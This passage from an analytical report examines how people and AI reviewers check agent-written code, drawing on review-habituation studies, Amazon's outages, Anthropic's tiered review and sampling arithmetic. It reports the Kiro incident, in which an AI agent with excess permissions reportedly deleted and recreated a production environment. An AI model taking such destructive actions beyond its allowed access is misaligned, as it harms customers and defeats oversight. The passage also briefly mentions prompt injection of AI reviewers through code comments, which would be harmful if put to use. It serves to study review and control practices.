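| | Earned trust | Backlog pressure | Habituation | What happened |
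|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals of agents' changes | Rise | Rise | Rise | Rose |
| Approvals of people's changes | Little change | Probably rise | Little change | Fell |
| Comments per review | Fall, if there is less to criticise | Fall | Fall | Fell |
| Wait for a review | Little change | Lengthens | Little change | Lengthened |
| Faults among approved changes | No increase | Increase | Increase | Not measured |

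Backlog pressure alone explains the wait, but it explains the difference between agents' and people's changes only if reviewers avoided cutting the time they spent on their colleagues' work. Earned trust and habituation differ clearly only in the last row, which has no data.

The researchers used the comments to choose between these explanations. They argue that a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent would approve more often but inspect the code as closely as before. However, such a reviewer would also inspect it less closely, because close inspection is less useful when the agent's faults are rarer.

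Earned trust and habituation can occur together. Suppose an agent's share of faulty changes falls from 30% to 15%, while the reviewer goes from catching 80% of them to catching 60%. The reviewer has become less careful, but the number of faulty changes that get through is still six per 100 submitted.

### Fewer comments or more approvals?

Inline comments per review fell by 22%, but this could be mostly the rise in approvals showing up a second time. People generally comment when they want something changed, so a review that approves should contain fewer comments than one that doesn't. For simplicity, suppose that approvals contain no comments at all:

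*comments per review = share of reviews that don't approve × comments in each of those*

In the first tenth, 72.1% of reviews didn't approve. If approvals contained no comments, those reviews must have averaged 1.40 comments each to give the overall average of 1.01. In the last tenth, 57.6% didn't approve. At 1.40 comments each, the overall average would be 0.81, and the researchers measured 0.79. The higher share of approvals would then account for nearly all of the fall, without reviewers having written less when they objected. If approvals averaged 0.3 comments, it would still account for nearly two-thirds of the fall.

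Yu and colleagues also point out that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most were the ones whose comments fell most. That would happen for the same reason.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up study of the same 400 reviewers, examined the content of their comments. The comments' length and specificity, which might fall if reviewers were skimming, stayed about the same overall. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. References to specific functions, files or lines were about as common at the end as at the beginning, and so were requests for action. Individual reviewers' comments did change over time, but in different directions.

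This is mild evidence against habituation, but it can't rule it out, because a reviewer who approves without reading leaves no comment to analyse. Yu, Liu and Zhang found that approval rates tended to change before how technical the comments were, and found little sign of the reverse. This suggests that a company can't rely on the wording of comments for an early warning.

### What the longer wait means

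The 13.5-hour wait runs from the opening of a pull request to its review, so it includes time when nobody was reading the code. A developer who opens a pull request at 7 p.m. and gets a review at 8:30 the next morning has waited 13.5 hours, even if the reviewer spent two minutes on it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that reviewers had longer queues, put routine agent work at the back, or received it at different times of day. They had no record of reading time, so they inferred from the comments that people spent less time actively inspecting code.

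The wait may also have grown because teams began treating agents' work more like everyone else's. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, analysed 2,860 public projects and found that the median agent pull request took about 20 minutes to merge in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026. The time for human-written ones rose from about five hours to eight. Some of the extra delay could be a good sign, because 20 minutes leaves another person little time to notice a pull request, let alone read it.

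### Did the code get better?

Agents were certainly improving. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites a rise in scores from 1.96% to 78.4% between August 2024 and April 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real problems from GitHub projects. That period includes all seven months of the review data. Benchmark scores don't show how many faults reached these reviewers, but at least some of the improvement very likely did.

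Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. For each reviewer, they estimated how approval depended on the date and on how many reviews the person had already done, and the number of reviews mattered more. This is a reasonable argument against the simplest version of earned trust, in which approvals rose because companies released better models. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, and 17 reviews are very few for separating the two effects.

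The agent's code may also improve as the reviewer gains experience, rather than with calendar time. A reviewer like Ana, who also assigns the tasks, learns to write them more clearly and to avoid giving the agent jobs it does badly. By her fortieth review, she may be seeing better code from the same model. She would then approve more often and comment less, but her opinion of her colleagues' code wouldn't change.

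Rejections are a poor measure of quality. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found clear failures by the agent in only 35.7% of rejected pull requests, and no visible reason in another 33.1%. A team may close a pull request because someone else fixed the problem first or the team no longer wants the feature.

### How many agent pull requests does a person review?

Every pull request in the data on the 400 reviewers had a human review, though some reviews may have been no more than a click. Many agent pull requests have no recorded human review at all. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), which also used AIDev, found no recorded human participation in 84% of 33,596 agent pull requests.

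The 84% figure mostly reflects which projects use agents heavily, and is weak evidence about whether reviewers treat agents differently from colleagues. In projects that also had human-written pull requests in the data, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. In the remaining projects, the share for agents' pull requests comes to only about 10%.

In the shared projects, about a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of their comments on human-written code. This fits the idea that many of these reviewers were also directing the agent, which would make them partly makers.

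Duma and colleagues warn that a maintainer may inspect a change without leaving a trace. Their data couldn't distinguish silent approval from no review, so they counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed. The 84% is therefore an upper limit on the share of changes nobody looked at.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a much higher review rate at 224 organisations that develop AI. In June 2026 people had reviewed 71% of merged pull requests with detectable AI use and 79% of the others, excluding accounts that submit very large numbers of changes. These organisations may well be more careful than the average project, but the rate is also higher because Bodkin and colleagues counted silent approvals as reviews. Only 20–26% of the pull requests had an inline comment from a person, which is much closer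 to Duma and colleagues' 30%.

### A gap that depends on the weighting

In the months Bodkin and colleagues studied, the review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower than for other pull requests. That figure weights every pull request equally. The gap disappeared when the researchers instead averaged the projects' rates, giving more weight to projects with more core contributors. In June 2026, the weighted rates were 78.1% and 78.2%.

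Suppose a project with ten contributors merges 100 AI-written changes and reviews 80% of them, while a project with one contributor merges 300 and reviews 60%. Counting pull requests gives:

*(80 + 180) ÷ 400 = 65%*

Weighting the two projects by their contributors gives:

*(10 × 80% + 1 × 60%) ÷ 11 = 78%*

Both are correct. The first is more relevant to maker-checker because it shows how many changes went in without a second person reviewing them, and a fault in an unreviewed change does the same damage whether the project has one contributor or ten. The second describes the project that a typical contributor works on.

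The size of the decline in comments also depends on whether they are counted per line or per pull request. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell by more than half for pull requests without detected AI use and by nearly two-thirds for those with it, both measured against the same 2024 rate. Bodkin and colleagues see this as a sign of reduced attention and use it to help argue for auditing whether developers understand their code. But pull requests also got much longer, and comments per reviewed pull request fell less, from about 1.45 in early 2024 to 1.1 in June 2026, with almost no difference between AI-assisted changes and the others.

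That is a fall of about 24%, close to the 22% that Yu and colleagues found in a different period. It also happened in changes with no detected AI use, so getting used to agents may not be the main cause. However, many of these "other" changes probably contained AI-written code that left no marker, which makes the comparison less reliable.

### More discussion, but less follow-through

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Yu and colleagues. Across 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects, reviews by people had 11.8% more rounds of comments when the code was written by AI than when it was written by humans.

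The difference is small in absolute terms. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so 11.8% more is about 0.2 of a comment, and the total includes agents' own replies. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, then admitted that it couldn't create one, and the reviewer asked it to say so before offering next time. The conversation took a lot of effort but involved little scrutiny of the code.

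People also asked fewer questions about why agents' code was written as it was. Such questions made up 17% of their opening comments, compared with 31% for human-written code. After the first round of human comments, 17.5% of conversations about agents' code ended with a related change to the code, compared with 47.6% for human-written code.

Zhong and colleagues studied only changes that drew a comment, including 6,519 conversations that people started about agents' code. If reviewers approved most of an agent's work without reading it and argued at length about the rest, the conversations would get longer while checking got worse. Their result is therefore compatible with both habituation and earned trust.

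### One approval, counted five ways

Suppose Copilot opens a pull request to fix the postcode form at Ana's request. Ana reads the diff, approves it without comment, and someone merges it. The five studies would record this differently:

| Study | How it would count Ana's approval |
|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | An approval with no comments |
| Duma and colleagues | Not reviewed |
| Bodkin and colleagues | Reviewed by a person other than the author |
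| Agarwal and colleagues | Reviewed, but independently only if Copilot counts as the author |
| Zhong and colleagues | Left out, because nobody commented |

If many reviewers stopped commenting and approved silently instead, Yu and colleagues would see approvals rise, Duma and colleagues would no longer count their reviews, and Bodkin and colleagues would see no change in the review rate. If Ana had written "looks good", Duma and colleagues would have counted it as human review, but *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) excluded such comments when measuring how thoroughly people reviewed agents' work.

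The share of agent pull requests that had an independent reviewer depends heavily on who counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues found that in a typical project, the person who invoked the agent was the only one involved in 40.1% of merged agent pull requests. Somebody else was involved in another 25.4%, and the rest had no human review. If the agent is the author, 65.5% had an independent reviewer, compared with 48.0% of human-written pull requests, but the share drops to 25.4% if the agent is only a tool. GitHub's requester rule and the maker-checker rule are both closer to treating the agent as a tool, because Ana asked for the change.

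Agarwal and colleagues also found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the share for human-written ones. They describe this trend as the opposite of habituation. But they measured whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues measured the outcomes of reviews. Reviews can become more common and also easier to pass. Most of the fall also came after July 2025, when Yu and colleagues' data ended.

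Reviewing more changes can by itself raise the approval rate. Suppose a team merges 50 easy changes without review and reviews 50 hard ones, approving 30% of the hard ones at the first review. It then starts reviewing 40 of the easy ones too, and approves 60% of those at the first review. The approval rate rises from 30% to 43%, although the reviewers are as strict as before and are checking more of the code.

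### Rotating reviewers and rereading approvals

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many agent pull requests, and inspecting long runs of approvals a second time. Rotation makes sense if the problem is that reviewers have become habituated to approving. If the agent has earned their trust, rotation replaces someone who knows its weaknesses with someone who has to learn them. If the problem is a backlog, rotation doesn't reduce the amount of code to read.

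A second inspection can help explain why a reviewer's approval rate has risen. A team could have someone reread 100 changes that the reviewer approved early on and 100 recent ones, without telling them which are which. If the recent batch contains clearly more faults, the reviewer has become too lenient. If it contains no more than the early batch, the rising approval rate is probably not a problem.

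## Senior sign-off at Amazon and selective review at Anthropic

When agents write more code than reviewers can read, a company can ask for more human approval or less. Amazon reportedly asked for more after a run of outages in early 2026. Anthropic still requires human approval for its riskiest code but lets AI reviewers approve some of the rest.

### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, failed for 13 hours. Employees told the Financial Times that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, hit a problem while working by itself and decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*. Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people before pushing a change. But this time it had the permissions of the person running it, and a human error gave it more access than expected,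 according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*.

Amazon blames the outage on a misconfigured role, which it calls user error, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It says the outage affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions.

The two accounts differ on whether Kiro was to blame, but in both the access controls failed. A third approver probably wouldn't have helped, since Kiro apparently didn't need approval from the first two. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems (the ones customers use), which addresses the problem more directly.

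### The reported sign-off rule

In March 2026, four high-severity incidents hit Amazon's retail website in one week. One of them stopped shoppers from checking out for six hours, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, asked staff to attend a meeting about the outages. His briefing note said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change, according to the Financial Times story *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. An early version of a document for the meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting, but the newspaper saw both versions.

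Amazon disputes much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI are false. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company specifically denied the senior sign-off rule.

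Amazon may have tightened approvals even if that denial is accurate. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before deployment. These requirements wouldn't be specific to AI if they applied to every change, whether or not the engineer used AI to write it.

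A senior engineer could have caught the wiki error, because someone who has worked on a system for years may know which pages are out of date. The drawback is the time that reviews take. Suppose eight junior and mid-level engineers each submit four AI-assisted changes a day, and two senior engineers share the reviews. At 15 minutes per change, each senior engineer spends four hours a day reviewing. If output doubles, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied, each spends eight hours.

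There seem to be no public figures on whether stricter approval reduced Amazon's outages. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), an October 2026 memo to the company's engineers, favours judging AI use by long-term outcomes. It calls counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" as measures, though it adds that they have so far correlated well with results. By that standard, Amazon would have to judge a sign-off rule by outages rather than by the number of sign-offs.

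Amazon's own experts also differ on how much to trust human review. Fortune (2026) reports that Werner Vogels, the chief technology officer, thinks AI coding tools make people's ability to review and fact-check code more important. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that a top security engineer at the company thinks human approval fails because people are inconsistent. Guidance on the AWS security blog falls between these views, suggesting that automated checks might be enough for many low-risk changes while riskier ones need a person. That is much closer to Anthropic's approach than to the rule in Treadwell's note.

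### Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic sorts its code by risk, according to Clinton, and some entire codebases still require strict human approval. Elsewhere, several AI reviewers examine each pull request, each looking for a narrow kind of problem, and Claude can approve and merge some changes. The company logs every automated approval with its reasoning, and people later read a sample weighted towards the riskier ones. A separate set of tests covers rules that must always hold, such as "user A can never read user B's data", and triggers extra manual reviews.

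Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, quotes two members of the team that builds Anthropic's coding agent on how they decide which code people no longer need to review. A code owner still reviews every change to the core of the product by hand, but an AI reviewer now does the whole review for the "outer layers". This transition took more than six months. People reviewed everything at first, and stopped reviewing particular files once the AI reviewer was catching "100% of the issues there".

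That figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If the AI reviewer caught all of 30 known issues, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 10%. The count also leaves out any issue that neither the AI nor a person noticed. When a pull request later causes an incident, though, the team adds it to the count and to a set of test cases that future versions of the reviewer have to catch.

New AI reviewers start in a trial period that Anthropic calls "shadow mode", in which a person has to approve their comments. This is a good way to find false alarms, but someone who reads only the reviewer's comments won't learn what it missed. The security team looks for some of these misses by trying to get malicious changes past the reviewer.

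The reviewer that Anthropic sells started with less authority. When Anthropic launched it in March 2026, the company told customers in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that the reviewer "won't approve PRs", because that was still a decision for people.

### Mostly the companies' own figures

Because journalists saw them, the leaked Amazon documents are outside evidence that managers were worried about AI-assisted changes. They are much weaker evidence that AI caused the outages. Someone may have deleted an early draft's reference to AI because it was a wrong guess or because it was embarrassing.

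Nearly everything known about Anthropic's system comes from Anthropic, which also sells the reviewer, at an average of $15–25 per review. Its figures are:

| Anthropic's figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% | Whether the comments found serious faults |
| Engineers mark under 1% of findings as incorrect | How many faults the reviewer misses, and how many wrong comments engineers simply ignore |
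| 84% of pull requests over 1,000 lines get findings, compared with 31% of those under 50 lines | How many faults each group contained |
| Current reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents | How well the reviewers do on new kinds of bug |

The last figure is the most useful because it concerns bugs that reached customers. It also means the reviewers would have missed about two-thirds of them. They could catch a smaller share in future incidents, since the company has had time to adapt them to the old ones.

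Clinton also cites Intercom, a software company that automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. Its deployments doubled while downtime from breaking changes fell by 35%, so downtime per deployment fell by about two-thirds. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that automatic approval was safe, because the other 81% of pull requests may account for most of the improvement.

### Approval limits for code

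Most of these controls have a close equivalent in a payments department:

| Payments department | Software company | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| A manager approves junior clerks' payments | Amazon's reported senior sign-off | Before the merge |
| Payments above a set amount need a second signature | Two reviews for Amazon's critical systems, code owners at Anthropic | Before the merge |
| The system pays small invoices automatically if they match the order | AI approval of Anthropic's lower-risk code | Before the merge |
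| An auditor reads a sample of past payments | People read a sample of Anthropic's automated approvals | After the merge |

The rule in Treadwell's note depends on who made the change and with what tools, while a value threshold depends on how much the company could lose. Potential loss is usually a better reason to add an approver. Under the reported rule, a junior engineer who used AI to correct a help page would need a senior colleague's approval, but a senior engineer who rewrote the checkout by hand would not.

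A diff doesn't show how much is at stake in a code change the way an invoice shows the amount of a payment. Anthropic describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine but would have broken authentication, the step that verifies who a user is. The AI reviewer flagged it, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it themselves. A threshold based on the number of lines would have given this change the least scrutiny.

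Anthropic's tiers and code owners therefore depend on where the code is. Vercel, which hosts websites, instead has an AI model rate the risk of each change. In its largest codebase, 58% of pull requests merge without human review. The model has to quote lines from the diff before it gives a rating, so it can't rely on the pull request's title alone. Vercel tuned the model to err towards rating changes "high" risk, and it gives that rating to 92% of security changes and 93% of those affecting data integrity.

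The other 8% of security changes may skip human review. The model also rates a change as low risk when it finds no evidence of risk in the diff. This works for a new text colour, but not when the danger comes from something the agent left out, such as a permission check.

### Reading a sample

Suppose AI reviewers approve 10,000 changes, 20 of which are bad, and people read a random 5% of them. The chance that the sample includes at least one bad change is:

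*1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64%*

On average, the readers find one bad change and leave 19 in the product, assuming they recognise every bad change they read. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding any falls to 40%.

Reading 500 changes at ten minutes each takes about 83 hours, compared with 1,667 hours for all 10,000. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad change, the company would have to read about 14% of the 10,000, and around 17 bad changes would remain.

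A sample is better for measuring how often the AI reviewers make mistakes, but people have to read many changes to get a precise estimate. If they find one bad change in a sample of 500, the full 10,000 could plausibly contain anywhere from one to about 110. If they find none, there could still be as many as 60.

Weighting the sample by risk, as Anthropic does, can help enormously. Suppose 12 of the 20 bad changes are among the 1,000 that look riskiest, and people read 400 of those and 100 of the rest:

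| How people choose the 500 changes | Bad changes found, on average | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 64% |
| By risk, with 12 of the 20 bad changes rated risky | 4.9 | 99.8% |
| By risk, with none of the bad changes rated risky | 0.2 | 20% |

The last row shows why a company should still read a random sample of changes. If the risk ratings are wrong, a sample based on them will mostly miss the evidence of the error.

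Neither kind of sample stops a rare, severe change. If one automatic approval in 10,000 exposes every customer's data, a random 5% sample has a 95% chance of missing it, and a reader who does find it may be too late. Citibank's reconciliation found the Revlon error within hours of the start of the next working day, but the money had already gone. Sampling suits changes that the company can easily undo. It also works better when people use each fault they find to search for similar ones. For example, a reader who spots the code that rejects D6W postcodes can look for the same rule in every other form.

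### Mirage and SOC 2

Mirage's *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* argues that a software company can drop most human review and still comply with SOC 2. Mirage increased its throughput of code changes by 146% in a year, after adjusting for headcount, and found that human review was the remaining problem. If its engineers had spent the same total hours on review as before, each change would have received about 41% as much review time.

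CC8.1, the SOC 2 criterion for changes, doesn't require a second person to read them. Mirage says that companies usually meet it with human review, but that other controls can be enough if they show that nobody can release a change alone. These controls are a form of separation of duties in which software is the second party.

The argument works only if the developer can't control that software. If Ana can edit the reviewer's instructions, or keep requesting reviews until one passes, as she might with Copilot's approvals, she can still ship a change alone. Clark and Wilson's 1987 rule barred anyone who certifies a program from running it on live data. Similarly, the AI reviewer shouldn't approve changes made by the people who configure it.

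It isn't clear how readily auditors accept AI-only approval. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on a forum run by the compliance software company Vanta, a practitioner whose team was considering it asked whether anyone had passed an audit that way and how to stop Vanta's automated tests from flagging these merges as failures. Even a clean audit would show only that a company followed its own procedure, not whether the AI reviewers caught the faults.

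### When the maker and checker share a model

At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code and also reviews it. Clinton argues that several narrow reviewers are better than one general reviewer, partly because they "do not share biases and blindspots". That claim is probably too strong. A reviewer that looks only for security holes won't get distracted by style, and one that starts fresh hasn't seen the writing agent's reasoning. But reviewers built on the same model have the same training. If the model has learned the false rule that every Irish postcode starts with a letter and two digits, giving it five different review jobs won't correct the error. As with the three approvers at Citibank, even a small share of errors common to all the checkers can cancel most of the benefit of adding more.

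Anthropic's reviewers get some independent evidence because they can look up past incidents. If a customer once complained about D6W, a reviewer that finds the complaint can catch the error despite starting with the same false belief as the writing agent. The rule that user A can never read user B's data is also independent of the writing agent, as long as that agent can't change the test that checks it.

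Automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to work out what a program can do, can also help check code. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes an AWS technique that combines it with AI and is meant to find rare bugs that the most advanced models miss. Automated reasoning isn't subject to a model's habitual mistakes or a reviewer's fatigue, but someone still has to state what the program should do. A proof that the form accepts every postcode with a letter and two digits would be valid even though the form would still reject D6W.

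Attackers can also exploit a shared model. Text that hijacks the agent writing the code may also hijack the one reviewing it, whereas a human reviewer would probably just find it strange.

### Pull requests that only AI reviewed

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared agents' pull requests that only people had commented on with those that only AI reviewers and other review bots had. The data come from AIDev, the same public collection that Yu and colleagues used:

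| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |
| Only bots | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |

The study concludes that AI reviewers should assist people rather than replace them. That may be right, but a merge rate is weak evidence for it. If 30 out of 100 changes are faulty, a perfect reviewer would let 70 through, while one who approved everything would let all 100 through and have the higher merge rate.

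Pull requests that only a bot commented on are also likely to be ones the maintainers didn't care about. They would often go unmerged even if the bot's review was excellent. The bots in this comparison only commented, without approving or rejecting anything, so the study can't show how well AI approval works.

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that poor comments were part of the problem. They searched the comments on the 98 closed, bot-reviewed pull requests for words about serious matters such as crashes, security and performance. In 60% of these pull requests, fewer than about a third of the comments contained any of these words. But they didn't search the comments on the merged pull requests, which may have been equally poor. A useful comment about D6W might also contain none of these words.

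The data are from 2025, and the models have improved a lot since. A better study would assign similar changes at random to AI or human approval, then count the faults that reached users.

### The case for ending human review

Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, goes much further than Anthropic. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues that agents can already serve all the main purposes of review, which are finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. In Monperrus's view, having people review code written by agents is a dead end. Agents produce long, plausible code with subtle errors that are hard to see in a diff, so reviewers end up approving it without properly checking it, and the queue grows as the agents get faster.

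The criticism of how people review agents' code is fairly convincing, and it fits the company that doubled its output, where approvals without comments roughly tripled. But it doesn't show that agents review that code well, and the paper's evidence for that is weaker. The paper contains no new experiment. Much of its evidence of agents' ability comes from SWE-bench, which tests whether they can fix problems, not whether they can find faults in someone else's fix. Most of the studies it cites on review itself are from 2022 and 2023.

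More recent results are mixed. Using a model from July 2026, the best AI reviewer in Yang and colleagues' tests caught 71.9% of known bugs. Daniel Vaughan's similarly titled *The End of Code Review?* reports that review agents together handled only about 40% of real review tasks on c-CRAB, a benchmark published in March. The two tests measure different things, and both may understate what current models can do.

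Monperrus answers several objections. To guard against missed defects, a company could run several agents, preferably based on different models, and merge only if all of them agree. Reviewers that specialise in security could address blind spots that the writing and reviewing models share. Monperrus would leave ethical questions, such as whether a change invades users' privacy, to product planning and to monitoring after release. Monperrus concedes that nobody has fully solved prompt injection, which could let an attacker instruct the reviewer through a code comment.

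In *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, Crosley accepts that agents can replace the person who reads a diff line by line looking for defects, but argues that review is still necessary. For example, review also spreads knowledge of the code through the team. An agent can write an excellent explanation of every change, but a team that doesn't read the explanations will understand less of its own code each month.

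Monperrus also argues that human review now costs more than it is worth for routine changes. Human review is worthwhile if:

*chance of a fault × chance the person catches it × damage > cost of the review*

Suppose a review costs $50, 1% of changes are faulty and a person catches half of the faults. Review then pays for itself if a fault would do more than $10,000 of damage. If an AI reviewer first removes 60% of the faults, and a person catches only a quarter of the rest because they are harder to see, the break-even point rises to $50,000. A fault in most changes to help pages and colours would do far less damage than that. For a change that could do $10 million of damage, the same review would still prevent $10,000 of damage on average.

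Better AI reviewers therefore raise the threshold for human review but don't remove the need for it. Monperrus largely agrees, despite the paper's title, and would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code where a named person must take legal responsibility. In practice, Monperrus and Anthropic disagree mostly about which changes need human review.

### Asking people to explain the code

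Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to check whether anyone still understands the code. They designed the audits for leading AI companies, where a flaw in research code could affect the next model. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work, which may include hundreds of commits across many pull requests, and question the people responsible for it.

The auditors study the work before they tell the team, then schedule a meeting soon enough that nobody has time to cram. For up to about 90 minutes, team members explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI tools to find and display the code, but not to answer questions. Nobody has to know everything, as long as someone can explain each important part. The auditors want evidence that whoever explains a part already understood it when the team approved the work.

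If the team fails, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. Repeated failures can lead the company to withdraw earlier releases. The company shouldn't punish individuals, partly because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to bluff.

Jeffrey Stephan's deposition was a little like this, since a lawyer's questions revealed what his signature had hidden.

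The audits also only sample the work, so they are much better at finding widespread problems than rare ones. If teams don't understand a quarter of their work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they don't understand 5% of it, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. With two auditors and two team members at each 90-minute meeting, 17 audits would take 102 working hours, plus the auditors' preparation. That is a small expense for a large AI company, though finding auditors with enough expertise could be difficult.

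Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that a company racing its competitors might weaken the audits, and that auditors who depend on the company for income or access might go easy on it. They would prefer outside auditors whom the company doesn't choose. Nobody has tried the audits yet, so the grading rules are untested and the failure rate at real companies is unknown.

A team can also explain its work confidently and be wrong. The three people who approved the Revlon payment could have explained in detail why they believed, mistakenly, that the wash account would keep the principal inside the bank. An auditor who had learned about Flexcube only from them would probably have passed them, while one who had read the manual would have asked about the two empty fields.

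## How checking code differs from checking a ledger entry

Code is harder to check than a ledger entry in most ways, but a code reviewer has the big advantage of being able to run the code repeatedly before approving it. An accounts payable checker can't test a payment by making it.

### Something to compare with

The town had its own record of the benches' quantity and price before the supplier's invoice arrived. A diff is often written from only a sentence or two of instructions, so the checker has to work out what the code should do before judging whether it does it.

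Reviewers struggled to understand code changes long before coding agents existed. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) observed and interviewed 17 Microsoft employees, many of whom said that understanding the change was their main difficulty. Agents may have made this worse. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners what makes AI-written changes harder to approve than human-written ones. The most common reason, mentioned by 40.5% of the 158 who found them harder, was missing project context, such as undocumented constraints and earlier technical decisions.

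Reviewers often supply that context themselves. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research in which most human interventions in agents' pull requests were guidance, including explanations of a project's conventions.

### Totals that must balance

In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction adds the same amount to the debits and the credits. If a clerk enters $11,400 on one side and $11,040 on the other, the totals won't match, and the checker can see that something is wrong without knowing what the transaction was for. Code has no such total, so errors are harder for the checker to spot.

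The closest equivalent to checking a ledger entry is running automated checks that reject code for contradicting itself, for example by using a function that doesn't exist. GitHub considers these errors much less dangerous than code that "compiles, passes every test, and is wrong".

Balanced books can also be wrong. If the clerk sends the right amount to a thief, the debits still equal the credits and the bank statement matches the ledger.

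### A changed bank account and a changed login rule

Suppose the town gets an email saying the bench supplier has changed banks. The clerk updates the account number and enters the $11,400 payment. The order, the receiving report and the corrected invoice all match, because they are compared only on quantity and price. The checker still needs to know whether the supplier sent the email, and can find out by calling the phone number already on file.

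Now suppose customers complain that a website logs them out while they are filling in the address form, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. When customers log in, the site gives their browser a token, a short piece of signed data that proves who they are and expires after an hour. The authentication service accepts a token if its signature is genuine *and* it hasn't expired. The agent changes "and" to "or":

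| Token | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, not expired | Accepted | Accepted |
| Genuine, expired | Rejected | Accepted |
| Forged, not expired | Rejected | Accepted |
| Forged, expired | Rejected | Rejected |

The complaints stop because the service now accepts genuine tokens after they expire. A new test for this would pass on the new code and fail on the old code, as GitHub recommends. The existing test for forged tokens might use one that has also expired, which the service still rejects, so that test would pass too. But anyone can now forge a token with an expiry date next year and log in as any customer.

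This example is invented, but it resembles the one-line change that Anthropic's AI reviewer flagged. Anthropic describes that kind of failure as "easy to read past in the diff but obvious once pointed out".

| | New bank account | New login rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the checker sees | A new account number on an $11,400 payment | One changed word |
| A check that would expose the problem | Calling the supplier's old number | Trying a forged token that hasn't expired |
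| Who would think of that check | Any trained clerk | Someone who understands tokens |
| What the organisation could lose | $11,400, plus later payments until the supplier complains | Control of every customer's account |
| Undoing it | The bank may be unable to recover the money | Changing the word back takes minutes, but any stolen data stays stolen |

Each check takes only a few minutes, but the clerk can use the same procedure for every new bank account, while the reviewer has to invent a check for this change. The clerk can also see the payment's amount, but nothing in the diff shows the reviewer that every customer's account is at risk.

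### Running the code

Once somebody has thought of the forged token, a computer can try all four kinds of token in well under a second. The team can also repeat the test on every later change, whereas a phone call to the supplier confirms only one account number on one day.

But the agent probably won't write a test for forged tokens, so the reviewer gets the full benefit only by trying something the agent didn't, as the two engineers at Bashi found.

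### Changes that affect each other

Ledger entries are mostly independent of each other. If a checker approves the wrong amount for a payment for benches, the payment for road salt is still correct. Exceptions include duplicate invoices and large purchases that someone splits to stay under an approval limit.

Code changes all become part of one program, so two changes that work separately can fail together. The number of possible pairs among *n* changes is:

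*n × (n − 1) ÷ 2*

A team that merges 100 changes a week has 4,950 pairs of changes, and one that merges 200 has 19,900. If one pair in 5,000 clashes, doubling the output raises clashes from about one a week to four. Real teams should have fewer because most changes touch unrelated parts of the program. Still, a reviewer who reads one diff at a time can easily miss a clash, so this difference from ledger entries makes the checker's job harder. Running the full test suite on the combined code will catch some clashes.

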